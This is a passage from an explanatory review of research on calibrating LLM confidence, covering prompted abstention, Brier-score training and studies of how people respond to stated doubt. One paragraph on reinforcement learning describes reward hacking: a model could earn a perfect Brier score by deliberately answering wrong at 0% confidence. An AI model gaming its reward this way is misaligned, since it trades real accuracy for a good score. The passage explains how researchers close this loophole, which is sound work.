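I-CALM asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with I-CALM withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. When it was told only to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions.

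The paper's main claim is a 28.7% improvement in abstention quality over a fixed external threshold on stated confidence. That figure averages a 78% gain for Llama 3 8B, a 16% gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

The answers that GPT-5 mini did give were still wrong 36% of the time. By the cost rule, a user should accept them unchecked only if an error costs less than 2.8 times as much as a check. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar limit for a newer model, GPT-5.5. The paper's self-questioning method raised the model's accuracy on short factual questions from 59% to 65%, with the model answering 85% of them.

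I-CALM's tests cover only short questions with one verifiable answer. Its prompt needs no labels, so anyone could use it on a disputed legal question, but penalising wrong answers means little when nobody can say which answer is wrong. A prompt for such questions could instead reward describing the disagreement, though the study didn't test this.

### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model with a score that rewards honest confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a version of the Brier score that covers every confidence the model might have stated:

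$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model states a confidence of $i$%, and $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to state 90% or 60%, the loss is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.585$. Training lowers this loss by making high confidence less likely on wrong answers and more likely on right ones.

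The researchers trained three small models on one set of general-knowledge questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B. The benefit varied across new kinds of question. Llama's ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning.

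Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together, but a model rewarded only for a good Brier score can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly at 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues show that adding 1 point for each right answer removes this incentive. A model that states confidence $c$ then earns $1-(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is $p$ and it states $c=p$, it earns $p^2$ on average, while a deliberate error earns at most 0.

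This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, because it can also be written as

$$1-(1-c)^2 = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt, \qquad -c^2 = -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

It's as if the model faced the same question under every threshold $t$, answering when $t$ is below its stated confidence and abstaining when $t$ is above. The model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly, because that leads to the right decision at every threshold. A hospital and a student could then use the same stated confidence with different values of $k$.

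Training a model to adjust to the stakes by itself has worked less well. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models in one 2025 experiment were given the threshold during reinforcement learning, but their decisions still didn't depend on it. In another experiment, a single model responded only weakly to the penalty, although models that were each trained for one high penalty did better than an external threshold.

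Neither ConfTuner's test sets nor the four used by Tan and colleagues contain professional questions. Both methods also need every training answer to be judged right or wrong. If a randomly chosen expert judged each answer, training would reward a model for stating the share of experts who agree with it, but neither study tried this.

### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Better confidence estimates help only if people act on them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers but still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

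In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with how much people trusted their answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

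These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the participants were not clinicians or lawyers answering questions in their own field. A specialist may spot an error a layperson would miss, or may ignore a warning because the answer matches a view they already hold. The effect of length is especially concerning in legal memos and clinical summaries, which are long even when the model is unsure.
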